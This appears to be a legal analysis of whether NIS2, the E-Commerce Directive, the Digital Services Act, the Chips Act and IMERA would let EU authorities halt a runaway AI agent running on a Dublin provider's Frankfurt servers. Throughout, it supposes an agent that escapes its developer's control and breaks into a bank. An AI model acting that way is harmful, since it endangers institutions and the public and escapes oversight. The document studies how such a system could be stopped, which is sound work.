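Germany's NIS2 law took effect in December 2025, and registration on the BSI's new portal began on 6 January 2026, according to Euro Security's *Cybersecurity law*. Luxembourg's law followed on 10 May 2026, according to *NIS2 is now in force in Luxembourg!* by the law firm Elvinger Hoss Prussen. The ILR regulates digital infrastructure there, according to Lexgo's *Luxembourg adopts a new cyber and resilience framework*. Amazon's cloud business has its European company in Luxembourg. If Amazon's main establishment is also there, a German request about its servers would go to Luxembourg.

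In July 2026, the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice for failing to transpose the directive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). The Dutch law came into force on 15 August, according to the Dutch government's *Cbw and Wwke enter into force today* (Digital Government, 2026).

The Irish cabinet has approved publication of the National Cyber Security Bill 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2 December), but parliament still has to pass it. Twelve sectoral authorities would supervise companies, led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which would also be the contact point for mutual assistance. An earlier draft made the telecoms regulator ComReg responsible for digital infrastructure, according to the encyclopedia article *National Cyber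 Security Bill 2024 (Ireland)*. If the new bill keeps that arrangement, a German request might have to pass from the NCSC to ComReg before anyone could instruct the provider.

The delay matters more in Ireland than it would in most countries of its size. A draft national plan calls the cyber threats to Ireland "disproportionate" because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there (O'Keeffe, *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups*, 2026). Under the main-establishment rule, those headquarters also tend to make Ireland responsible for services that run in other countries.

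Until the bill becomes law, an Irish authority cannot use the NIS2 powers against a company. The Court of Justice held in Kolpinghuis Nijmegen (1987) that a state's authorities may not rely on a directive against a private party if the state has not transposed it. The Commission's 2024 regulation on security measures applies directly in Ireland, but it contains no enforcement powers. Ireland could therefore refuse a German request on the ground that it lacks the competence. It might also struggle to authorise the BSI under Article 26(5), since the provider could question whether any Irish law entitled anyone to send the request.

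Ireland does have rules from 2018 that implement the first NIS Directive, which covered cloud providers but not data-center operators as such. The directive let authorities act against a cloud provider only after evidence that it had breached the directive's requirements, and required that authorities then have powers to demand information and a remedy. An Irish official could try to argue that stopping the agent is the remedy for poor security. This is a much weaker basis than an instruction about an incident, and it fails if the provider's security was adequate.

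Ireland's failure to pass a NIS2 law does not give Germany jurisdiction over the provider either. NIS2 lets other states step in when a non-EU company has appointed no representative, but not when the responsible state has no law. Ireland faces a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). This may speed up the Irish bill, but it does not give Germany authority over a server in Frankfurt.

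### What the January 2026 amendments would change

The proposed amendments to NIS2 would simplify the rules on jurisdiction, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026). But the three tests would not change for cloud and data-center providers that have an establishment in the EU. The duty to appoint a representative, which now applies only to certain digital companies, would extend to every essential or important entity outside the EU that offers services inside it.

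The larger change is that ENISA would help authorities assist each other, under a new Article 37a that the European Commission drafted to support cross-border supervision. The agency would analyse the cross-border risks within 15 months and update its report every year. It could recommend that authorities set up joint examination teams for particular companies. If those authorities asked, it could also take part in joint supervisory actions, as far as its resources allowed.

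A joint team could help in the Frankfurt case if it existed beforehand. German and Irish officials who had examined the provider together would know whom to call, and would probably agree more quickly on what to order. But ENISA could not instruct the provider, overrule an Irish refusal or set a deadline for an answer. The proposal does not amend Article 37, so it wouldn't fix the main weakness of mutual assistance in an emergency.

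ENISA's registry would expand to cover all essential and important entities. National contact points would also have to forward these entities' IP ranges, which would make it easier to trace an attacking server to its provider and the state that supervises that provider.

The amendments accompany a proposed new Cybersecurity Act. Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position on them in June 2026, according to *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* from the legislative tracker BILL.

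### The exception in the E-Commerce Directive

Germany does not have to rely on NIS2, because Article 2(6) of the directive leaves member states free to safeguard national security and maintain law and order. If Germany used another law against the Dublin provider, the main obstacle would be the E-Commerce Directive.

Under that directive's country-of-origin rule, an online service has to comply with the law of the member state where its provider is established. Article 3(2) bars other member states from restricting the service for reasons within the field that the directive coordinates, which includes the rules on starting and running an online service. The country-of-origin rule covers the Dublin provider's cloud service. It does not protect the American developer, because the directive applies only to providers established in the EU. It also does not protect the operator of the hall, which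 provides a largely physical service from within Germany.

Article 3(4) allows exceptions. The German measure would have to be proportionate and necessary for public policy, public health, public security or the protection of consumers, including investors. It would also have to target a given service that harms one of these interests or poses "a serious and grave risk" of doing so.

These grounds are much broader than an "incident" under NIS2. They could cover an agent that manipulated share prices without compromising any computer system, because stopping it would protect investors. The provider might argue that the agent, rather than the cloud service, is the danger. That argument would be strong against suspending a whole cloud region, but weaker against suspending the agent's account, because the computing the provider supplies to that account keeps the agent running.

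Normally, Germany would first have to ask Ireland to act. Germany could act itself only if Ireland did nothing or too little, and only after notifying Ireland and the Commission of its plans. Ireland's lack of a NIS2 law would make the first condition easier to meet, because a reply that Ireland could not act would satisfy it.

Article 3(5) lets a state skip both steps in urgent cases. Germany could order the provider to stop the workload the same night, then notify Ireland and the Commission "in the shortest possible time" and explain why it treated the case as urgent. An agent breaking into a bank is a very clear example of urgency. The other conditions still apply, so the order could not be broader than necessary.

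The Commission then examines the measure and, if it finds the measure incompatible with EU law, asks the state to end it. The order stays in place during this review unless a court suspends it. In Airbnb Ireland (C-390/18, 2019), however, the Court of Justice held that a company could resist a French licensing requirement because France had not notified it. A German authority that stopped the agent and then failed to notify the measure could therefore lose an otherwise sound case.

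The duties to ask and notify do not apply to court proceedings, including preliminary ones, or to acts in a criminal investigation. A German prosecutor investigating the attack on the bank would not have to contact the Irish authorities first.

A German official's power to issue an order has to come from German law, because Article 3 only removes an obstacle under EU law. Using a German cybersecurity power that duplicated NIS2 would be risky, because the provider could argue that Germany was evading the rule that gives Ireland sole jurisdiction. A power to protect the public from danger would be a safer basis.

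### Why the order must name a service

The exception covers measures against "a given" online service, and the Court of Justice has read those words narrowly. In 2021, Austria began applying a law that required large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for handling reports of illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok objected that their European companies were in Ireland. In Google Ireland (C-376/22), decided on 9 November 2023, the Court held that Austria could not use Article 3(4) to impose general and abstract duties on a category of services.

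The Court relied partly on the procedure, which requires a state to ask the provider's home country to act first. That request makes sense only if the state has a particular provider in mind. If each member state could apply its own general rules to foreign providers, those providers would also have to follow the laws of every country they served, which the country-of-origin rule exists to prevent.

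The judgment is less of a barrier in the Frankfurt case than it might seem. An order telling the Dublin provider to suspend one account because of what its agent was doing would concern a given service. The German law behind the order would be general, but a law that only empowers officials to issue individual orders probably restricts nobody until they issue one.

A country has less power to make providers based elsewhere prepare for such an emergency. Suppose Germany passed a law requiring every cloud provider serving German customers to maintain an emergency shutdown procedure for AI agents. Under Google Ireland, Germany could not use Article 3(4) to impose that duty on a provider established in Dublin, even if the purpose was public security. Germany could order the provider to stop an agent during the emergency, but it would need Ireland or EU lawmakers to ensure the provider was ready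 to do so.

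## Does the Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism reach cloud services?

Under NIS2 and the E-Commerce Directive, a German authority has to either cooperate with Ireland or act without it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, instead gives an emergency power to the European Commission, which can address decisions to companies anywhere in the EU. The DSA is the EU's main law on social networks, online marketplaces, search engines and other services that carry their users' content.

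The crisis mechanism in Article 36 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, and no cloud service is among them. Even the companies it covers choose their own response to a crisis. Other powers in the DSA cover cloud services, but they either depend on another law or require the provider to have broken the DSA.

### Where cloud services fit

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people, and places extra duties on narrower classes within that group.

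| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Transmits, caches or stores information that its users provide | Internet access, cloud computing |
| Hosting service | Stores information at a user's request | Cloud computing, web hosting |
| Online platform | A hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request | Social networks, marketplaces |
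| Very large online platform | A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, designated by the Commission | YouTube, X, Amazon Store |
| Very large online search engine | A search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, designated by the Commission | Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT |

Recital 29 gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, so the Dublin provider in the Frankfurt case runs a hosting service. Recital 13 excludes most cloud services from the next class, online platforms. A cloud or web-hosting service that provides the infrastructure for a website or app does not itself spread the website's or app's content to the public, so if a social network rents servers from a cloud provider, only the social network is a platform. A cloud service also stays outside the class if its public features are minor and ancillary, such as an option to share a stored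 file by public link.

Under recital 15, a provider with several services owes the stricter duties only for the services in the stricter class. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three American companies that dominate the European cloud market, all run designated services, including Amazon Store, Bing and Google Search. But the European Commission's list of designated services contained no cloud service on 24 July 2026. The Commission could therefore address a crisis decision to Amazon about Amazon Store, but not about its data centers.

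The operator of the data hall is probably outside the DSA, because the law covers only services provided at a distance and by electronic means.

A website where users publish AI models for anyone to download fits the Act's definition of an online platform much better than a cloud service does. Hugging Face is the best-known example, but the Commission has not designated it as a very large online platform.

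### Which AI services the Commission has designated

ChatGPT is the only AI chatbot that the Commission has designated in its own right. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

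The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer its users. This reasoning would not cover every AI system. The agent in the Frankfurt case may not offer web search, and it has far fewer than 45 million users.

Under Article 33(6), the special duties of very large services, including those under the Article 36 crisis mechanism, start four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation. For ChatGPT, that means January 2027, so the Commission could not use the mechanism against OpenAI in a crisis before then.

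An AI system can also come under these rules as part of another designated service. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026) gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

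The rules do not extend to the company that owns the servers in either case. Designating ChatGPT allows the Commission to investigate the service and "any related system", which could help it learn how and where the service runs. But under recital 13, the underlying cloud service still does not count as a platform, so the Commission would have to address a crisis decision to OpenAI.

### What the Commission can require in a crisis

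Under Article 36, a crisis occurs when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public health or public security in the EU as a whole or significant parts of it. Recital 91 mentions wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as possible causes. It doesn't mention cyberattacks or AI, but the list is not exhaustive.

An agent that had broken into one Spanish bank would be unlikely to meet this test, but one disrupting hospitals and payments in several countries probably would meet it. Unlike an "incident" under NIS2, the threat need not involve a compromised computer system, so convincing fake evacuation orders sent in large numbers might be enough.

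The Commission cannot act until it has a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services. The board consists of the Digital Services Coordinators, the national regulators that lead enforcement of the DSA. Each member state has one vote and a simple majority is enough, according to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*. Article 36 sets no deadline for the vote. The regulators could presumably vote within a day if they agreed on the danger, but they would first need evidence about a system that few of them had examined.

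The Commission can then require one or more designated services to take up to three actions:

1. Assess whether, and how, the service contributes significantly to the threat or is likely to do so.
2. Identify and apply measures to prevent, end or limit that contribution.
3. Report to the Commission on the assessment and the measures, either by a set date or at regular intervals.

The measures suggested in the DSA include changing the service's design, moderating content differently, adjusting the recommendation algorithm, labelling deepfakes and displaying official information prominently. Under Article 36(5), the provider decides which measures to take.

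The Commission's decision must give the provider a reasonable period to put its measures in place. The required actions can last at most three months. If the board recommends it, the Commission can extend them by up to three more months, though it is unclear from the text whether it can do so more than once. The Commission must publish the decision, monitor the measures and report to the board at least monthly. It must also report to the European Parliament and the Council once a year, and again three months after the crisis ends.

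If the measures don't work, the Commission can discuss them with the provider. After consulting the board, it can also order the provider to review them, but the provider still chooses what to do next. The DSA Observatory says a provider could apparently carry out the review and keep its original measures, but it still expects the Commission to influence the choice privately.

A provider that ignored the decision entirely would infringe the DSA. The Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after sending it preliminary findings and giving it at least 14 days to respond.

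### Could "measures" include suspending the service?

The DSA's crisis measures could arguably include switching off a feature. The measures it lists are only examples, and one of them is adapting the "functioning" of a service, which might extend that far. The measures also have to be effective. Suppose a chatbot let its users launch agents, and those agents were attacking hospitals. If only disabling the agents worked, the Commission could find every weaker measure ineffective and keep asking the provider to reconsider its measures. The provider would also be free to suspend the whole service voluntarily.

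However, the Commission could not order the suspension, because Article 36(5) leaves the choice of measures to the provider. The DSA's examples all assume that the service continues in some form. Article 36 expressly allows the Commission to order an end only to crisis measures that a provider has already introduced, for instance because the crisis is over.

Articles 51 and 82 of the DSA support this narrow reading. They allow access to a service to be restricted only as a last resort and through a court. The Commission could bypass those safeguards if Article 36 let it restrict access without a judge.

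### The dispute of 2022

The drafting history also weighs against a broad reading. The original DSA proposal had voluntary protocols but no crisis mechanism. Negotiators added the mechanism in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine and the Council banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. They did so because the Commission wanted the power to require extra measures from large platforms in such situations.

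In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations issued a statement against the draft. According to the DSA Observatory's summary, they objected that the Commission could declare an EU-wide emergency on its own, that the definition of a crisis was vague and that the measures had no time limit. Access Now, a digital rights group, warned of far-reaching restrictions on millions of people's freedom of expression and access to information.

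The final text addresses the first objection by requiring a recommendation from the board, although the Commission still makes the decision. The three-month limit addresses the third, but less completely if it can be extended repeatedly. To protect free expression, every action must be strictly necessary and proportionate, taking account of the rights in the EU's Charter. Publishing the decision also makes it easier to challenge.

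The DSA's definition of a crisis is still vague. The DSA Observatory notes that it takes up one sentence of a long article, that it covers threats as well as actual harm, and that recital 91 extends it to "emerging" conflicts. This vagueness would make it easier to treat a runaway AI system as a crisis. It would not help the Commission stop the system, because the DSA limits what the Commission can order much more clearly than when it can act.

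### Has the Commission ever used the mechanism?

The Commission appears never to have used Article 36. The Commission's list of designated services, which includes the main enforcement actions against each one, shows no crisis decision up to 24 July 2026. The list may be incomplete, but the Commission must publish any crisis decision, so one would probably have been noticed.

In November 2023, the Belgian member of the European Parliament Vandenkendelaere (2023) asked, in *Crisis response mechanism and so-called trusted flaggers*, what the Commission was doing about violent and illegal posts on the war between Israel and Hamas. He pointed out that the Commission could not activate the crisis mechanism because the board did not exist yet.

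The board was in place by Romania's presidential election in late 2024. The Commission, concerned about TikTok's role in the election, ordered the company to preserve documents and opened ordinary proceedings. A month later, a member of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about Elon Musk's possible interference in the German election through X. Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied in *Concerns about potential foreign interference and algorithm transparency in Germany* that the crisis mechanism was a tool for use only where strictly necessary. She otherwise relied on the investigation of X already under way.

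The Commission turned to Article 70, which lets it order interim measures against a designated service, when it wanted to act quickly against TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok that rewarded users for watching videos. On 22 April 2024, it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the disputed features within two days, so the Commission did not have to issue the order.

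Article 70 is a better basis than Article 36 for suspending a feature because it doesn't leave the choice of measure to the provider. To use it, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement, an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users, and a case that could end in a finding of non-compliance. From January 2027, the Commission could in principle order OpenAI to disable part of ChatGPT if those conditions were met. But if ChatGPT endangered a hospital that didn't use it, the Commission might struggle to show a risk to "recipients of the service". Like Article 36, Article 70 does not reach the cloud provider.

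### The voluntary crisis protocols

Article 48 provides for crisis protocols, which companies and authorities draw up in advance. The board can recommend that the Commission start the process. The Commission then encourages very large platforms and search engines to take part and can invite smaller ones. The article does not mention cloud providers.

A protocol should cover at least one of three measures: displaying official information prominently, naming a contact person for crises, and adding resources for work such as handling complaints about illegal content. It should also set out what activates it, who does what, how long the measures last and how they protect fundamental rights.

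Joining a protocol is voluntary, and the Commission can only ask the participants to revise one that isn't working. If a very large service joins, independent auditors check whether it keeps its commitments. The DSA Observatory argues that breaking them could also count as failing to reduce systemic risks, which can lead to a fine.

In November 2025, the Commission announced that it was preparing a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" with the board. The protocol is meant to help authorities coordinate when someone manipulates information on a large scale or across borders (Pingen 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). It could give regulators a tested way to reach each other at night, which would help if an AI system were flooding social networks with false reports. It would not give them a new power to stop the system, because a protocol cannot add to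 the DSA's powers.

### Orders against illegal content

Article 9 applies to every intermediary service, including the Dublin provider's. It covers orders from national courts and authorities to act against specific items of illegal content. Such an order could require the provider to delete certain files or block access to them.

"Illegal content" covers information in any form that is unlawful in itself or because of its connection to an unlawful activity. Stolen passwords on the agent's servers would probably qualify, as would malicious code the agent had written. The agent's own program is a harder case. An authority could argue that the program is illegal content because it is carrying out break-ins, but the developer could reply that the same program is lawful when it behaves as intended.

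Even if the authority won that argument, it could not base the order on Article 9. According to Recital 31, the legal basis for such orders has to come from another EU law or from national law. Article 9 requires the order to include that legal basis, the reasons the content is illegal, information that helps the provider find the content, and details of how to appeal. The provider must then tell the authority whether and when it acted.

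A German authority would therefore still need a power under German law and would have to rely on the exception in the E-Commerce Directive, which the DSA leaves unaffected. Under recital 27 of the DSA, such orders should generally go to the company technically able to act against the specific content, to avoid affecting other content. This favours sending the order to the cloud provider rather than the operator of the data center.

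The DSA's liability rules might have more influence on a hesitant provider. Under Article 6, a hosting provider is not liable for what its customers store if it doesn't know the material is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. If the Spanish bank sent the Dublin provider a detailed message showing that the agent was using the provider's servers for the attack, and the provider did nothing, it could lose this protection. The bank could then sue it if national law made hosts liable in such cases. That risk would give the provider a financial reason to stop the workload without waiting for an order.

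The message or order has to concern a specific case. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity, so a member state could not require cloud providers to search all their customers' data for signs of illegal activity by runaway agents.

### Restricting access through a court

The strongest measure in the DSA is a temporary restriction of access to a service. Article 51(3) makes it available against any intermediary, including a cloud provider. It involves several steps:

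1. The Digital Services Coordinator must have exhausted its other powers to end an infringement. The infringement must still be causing serious harm that no other power under EU or national law can avoid.
2. The coordinator requires the provider's management to adopt an action plan and carry it out.
3. If that fails, and the infringement involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator can prepare a request to a court. It must first give interested parties at least two weeks to comment.
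4. The court decides whether to restrict access, and the provider can take part in the proceedings. The restriction lasts four weeks. The court can allow the coordinator to extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions.

For very large platforms and search engines, Article 82 lets the Commission start the process. After exhausting its own powers, the Commission must give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. It can then ask the coordinator in the provider's home country to go to court. For ChatGPT, that coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Commission's follow-up to Parliament describes this route as an option for persistent infringements that cause serious and urgent harm. The follow-up doesn't mention the requirement of a criminal offence that threatens life or safety, but that condition probably still applies because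 Article 82 refers back to Article 51(3).

Besides taking weeks, this procedure is poorly suited to the Frankfurt case. The provider must have breached the DSA, and renting servers to a developer who loses control of an agent is not a breach. The break-in at the bank is a crime but does not obviously threaten anyone's life, although an attack on a hospital would. The coordinator would also have to explain why an instruction under NIS2 or an order under national law could not prevent the harm.

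The restriction might not stop the agent, because it applies to users' access to the service. Article 51(3) allows an order to be addressed to someone other than the provider, such as an internet company that blocks the service for its subscribers. Customers would then lose access while the servers in Frankfurt kept running. If the court instead ordered the cloud provider to cut off its customers, the order could affect everyone who used the service, because the article refers to the service concerned by the infringement, not to a single account.

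A Digital Services Coordinator can also act faster under Article 51(2), which lets it adopt interim measures against any intermediary to avoid a risk of serious harm, or ask a court to do so. Ireland has no NIS2 law, but its coordinator could use this power against the cloud provider.

The coordinator can use this power only for its tasks under the DSA, so in practice it needs a suspected breach of the DSA. Ignoring notices of illegal content could be one, since Article 16 requires hosting providers to handle them promptly and carefully. If the Dublin provider had received detailed notices about stolen data on the agent's servers and done nothing, the coordinator could order it to block access to the data. If the agent kept storing more stolen data, the coordinator might also be able to justify suspending the account.

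## Can the Chips Act's emergency toolbox halt computing?

The emergency toolbox in the Chips Act, the EU's law on semiconductors, cannot stop a workload, a service or a facility. At most, it could delay the arrival of new servers. Unlike the DSA, which lets platforms choose their own response to a crisis, the Chips Act lets the Commission order a particular factory to make particular products by a set date, and penalise it for every working day it refuses. But the Commission can use this power only during a chip shortage, against chip companies, and to get chips delivered.

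The crisis rules are in Chapter IV of the Chips Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Lawmakers adopted the act after the chip shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What counts as a semiconductor crisis

Article 23 sets two conditions, and a semiconductor crisis exists only if both are met:

1. There are significant shortages of chips, intermediate products or materials, caused by serious disruptions in the supply chain or serious obstacles to the chip trade inside the EU.
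2. The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to the point of seriously harming how those sectors function.

Recital 58 gives medical and diagnostic equipment as an example of such products. Annex IV lists 13 critical sectors, including energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure.

The act does not define "serious disruptions", "significant shortages" or "essential products", which leaves the Commission considerable latitude, according to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. In Freshfields' example, a war, blockade or natural disaster that severely disrupts the company making about 90% of the world's leading-edge chips would arguably meet both conditions.

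Even if the Commission reads these terms as broadly as possible, there has to be a shortage. In the Frankfurt case, the cloud provider, the Spanish bank and the developer all have the chips they need, so the first condition fails. The second would fail even if the agent disabled payments across Europe, because the agent, not a chip shortage, would have caused the harm to the banking sector.

An AI system could cause a chip shortage by breaking into chip factories and halting production. If enough output were lost, the Council could activate the crisis stage, but the crisis tools would only help hospitals and power companies get chips, not stop the AI system.

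Demand for AI can also cause a shortage. In 2026, manufacturers moved capacity from standard memory chips to the high-bandwidth memory that AI servers use. The shift led to price surges and severe shortages for European industries, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026). If hospitals could no longer repair their scanners as a result, the growth of AI data centers would be one cause of a semiconductor crisis. Even then, the Commission could not use the toolbox to cap the data centers' purchases or take back chips they had installed.

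### From alert to Council decision

A national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption in chip supply must alert the Commission without undue delay. The Commission then calls an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, a body of member state representatives chaired by a Commission official. The board discusses how severe the disruption is, whether member states should buy chips jointly as a precaution, and whether to start the crisis procedure.

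The Commission next assesses whether the two conditions are met and considers how a crisis stage would help or harm the chip industry and the critical sectors. If it has "concrete and reliable evidence", it can consult the board and propose that the Council activate the crisis stage. The emergency tools are available only after the Council does so.

The Council decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. It can activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months and extend it more than once. All the emergency measures end when the crisis stage ends.

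The act sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment or the Council's vote. Ministers could vote within days, but the Commission would first need evidence on production, stocks and the effects on critical sectors. That may be fast enough for a shortage that lasts months, but it is far too slow for a runaway agent.

The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage. The Commission's review of the act's record up to November 2025 describes a working board, early-warning measures and a simulation exercise with member states, but no activation. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) also criticizes the EU's inability to compel companies to provide information "outside a formally activated crisis". It discusses this gap alongside the interruption of supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia, which followed a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities.

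The Nexperia case suggests that the second condition is hard to meet. The shortage mainly hurt carmakers, and car manufacturing is not on the list of critical sectors, although transport is.

### The three tools

Once the crisis stage is active, Article 24 allows the Commission to use three tools where necessary and proportionate.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
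| Information request (Article 25) | Companies in the semiconductor supply chain | Answers about production capability, capacity and current disruptions | Fine of €300,000, or €50,000 for a small or medium-sized company |
| Priority-rated order (Article 26) | Certain chip factories and other chip companies | Accepting an order for crisis-relevant products and making them first | 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day of refusal, or 0.5% for a small or medium-sized company |
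| Common purchasing (Article 27) | No company, and only the member states that choose to join | The Commission buys chips on the states' behalf | None |

**Information requests** have the widest reach, but they don't cover most compute providers. The act defines the supply chain by what goes into producing semiconductors, such as materials, equipment, design, fabrication and packaging, which doesn't include renting out finished servers. Amazon and Google design some of their own AI chips, so the Commission might be able to question them as chip designers, at least if they do that work through a company in the EU. It could ask about chip production, but not about what their cloud customers are running.

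**Priority-rated orders** are the strongest of the three tools. They mainly bind plants that the Commission has recognised as the first of their kind in the EU, either as integrated production facilities or as open EU foundries, which offer some of their capacity to other companies. Recognised plants get benefits such as faster permits but must accept priority orders. The Commission can also bind chip companies that accepted this duty in return for public support, and companies already under a priority order from a non-EU government if that order significantly affects critical sectors in the EU.

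The Commission can issue a priority-rated order only as a last resort. It must consult the board, hear the company, set a deadline and offer a fair price. It cannot issue the order if the company cannot make the product or if the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden. Otherwise the company must comply, whereas it could refuse a priority request under IMERA. For a chipmaker with a turnover of €10 million a day, refusing would cost up to €150,000 per working day.

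A priority-rated order overrides the company's other contracts, and the company is not liable to customers for any breach that the order makes necessary. This protection covers only companies carrying out such an order, so a cloud provider that hesitates to stop an agent because it fears customers' claims could not rely on it.

**Common purchasing** begins when at least two member states ask the Commission to buy crisis-relevant products for them. Freshfields compares it to the EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. Common purchasing affects chipmakers only as potential sellers, and the participating states remain responsible for how the chips are used.

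The second and third tools are meant to supply critical sectors, one of which includes compute providers. Recital 63 bases the list of sectors on the annex to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which lists cloud and data-center services under digital infrastructure. If a shortage threatened Europe's data centers, the Commission could order a factory to make chips for them before serving its other customers.

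The formal beneficiary would probably be a server manufacturer rather than the Dublin provider, because Article 26 favours companies that build chips into products and companies that supply critical sectors. The beneficiary must also have taken precautions against the shortage and still been unable to avoid it.

### Could a priority order starve a data center of chips?

A priority order can hurt a data center indirectly. Factory capacity used to make chips for hospitals can't be used to make chips for servers, and the data center's contract gives it no way to insist on delivery. Freshfields advises companies outside the critical sectors to plan for delays to their own orders, and a data center might face the same delays if the Commission put hospitals first. Since AI needs a great deal of hardware, one could argue that the Commission would be restricting computing without issuing a stop order.

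The argument is weak for AI processors because the Commission has almost no factories to give such orders to. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Commission cannot tell a factory there whom to serve first. The Commission has more influence over simpler parts, such as the power chips that regulate a server's electricity supply, because Europe has a strong power electronics industry.

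Suppose the Dublin provider has 10,000 servers running in Frankfurt and has ordered 2,000 more. Each new server needs 20 power chips from a factory in Dresden, or 40,000 in total. Hospitals then run short of ventilators, the Council activates the crisis stage, and the Commission orders the factory to make 600,000 chips for ventilators first. The factory makes 100,000 chips a week, so the ventilator order takes six weeks and the new servers arrive six weeks late.

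The provider's capacity stays the same for those six weeks instead of growing by 20%. The 10,000 installed servers keep running, including the ones the agent is using.

Breakdowns would make little difference. If 5% of the servers failed each year and the provider could repair none of them without the delayed chips, it would lose about 58 servers (0.6% of the total) in six weeks, and 500 in a full year. The provider would also decide which customers to move to the remaining machines, and the order would not stop it from moving the agent's developer there.

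The Commission could not use a priority order to slow down an AI company either, because the order must be necessary to relieve a shortage in a critical sector. If its real purpose was to keep chips away from a data center, the factory could ask the EU courts to annul it as a misuse of powers. The same problem would arise if member states used common purchasing to buy up chips and keep them in a warehouse, because Article 27 allows such purchases only to address the supply disruptions behind the crisis.

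A delay of this kind could help slow the growth of AI over several years, but it cannot stop a system that is already running.

### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the act with a new regulation, COM(2026) 504, known as Chips Act 2.0. Article 39 of the proposal repeats the two-part crisis test almost word for word, and the Council would still have to activate the crisis stage. The proposal would also keep the three tools and their maximum penalties, but apply them to more companies.

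Priority-rated orders could go to "European semiconductor technology initiatives", a new category that replaces the two kinds of recognised plant and also covers makers of equipment and materials, packaging companies and some chip designers. They could also go to "strategic projects", a new group of large cross-border ventures that the Commission designates. One suggested area for these projects is AI chips and computing systems, including prototypes of complete server racks. A company that builds AI hardware could therefore receive a priority order, but the order would require it to deliver hardware, not to switch any off.

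The Commission would also be able to demand information before a crisis, after consulting the board at an extraordinary meeting. Article 38 would apply to companies along the "value chain", which the draft defines as running from a chip's conception to its end use. A cloud provider that assembles its own servers could well be included, and one that buys them ready-made might be. A company that intentionally or through gross negligence gave incorrect, incomplete or late answers could be fined up to €300,000.

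The answers might show where large numbers of AI chips are installed, which would interest an authority trying to find a runaway system. But the Commission could ask only for what it needed to assess the risk of a supply disruption, and Article 50 would forbid using the information for any purpose outside the regulation.

Article 32 is the part of the proposal most likely to bind data-center operators directly. It would let the Commission identify sectors as "risk-prone", and recital 79 names data centers as a candidate. The Commission would first recommend precautions. If the sector did not adopt them adequately, the Commission could require measures such as stockpiling chips or buying from more than one supplier. The draft lists no penalty for ignoring these requirements. An operator that followed them would have more spare parts, so diverting chips would affect it even less.

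Parliament and the Council are deciding on the proposal as equals under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Chips Act 2.0*. It was still a Commission proposal when Freshfields published its briefing on 27 August 2026, and the firm expected the wider range of addressees to be among the more contested parts. The 2023 act continues to apply until Parliament and the Council adopt a new text. The Commission also plans to produce a blueprint by mid-2027 that would set out who does what before and during a semiconductor crisis.

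## Does the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act stop services or keep them running?

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA) is designed to keep services running. It covers far more of the economy than the Chips Act, including cloud computing, but the Commission cannot use it to stop a workload, a service or a facility. The Commission also cannot use it to force a company to supply anything, because companies may decline its requests.

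IMERA's firmest limits apply to the member states. In a declared emergency, Article 21 bars them from certain restrictions on cross-border services. If the Council had listed cloud computing as essential to the crisis response, Germany could probably still stop the agent in the Frankfurt case, but might not be allowed to close the whole cloud region.

### A law against closed borders

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) is meant to keep goods, services and people moving across the internal market, the EU's area of free trade and movement. It was a response to early 2020, when member states dealing with COVID-19 banned exports of certain goods to each other and restricted travel, often without coordinating, which made shortages worse. The Act has applied since 29 May 2026.

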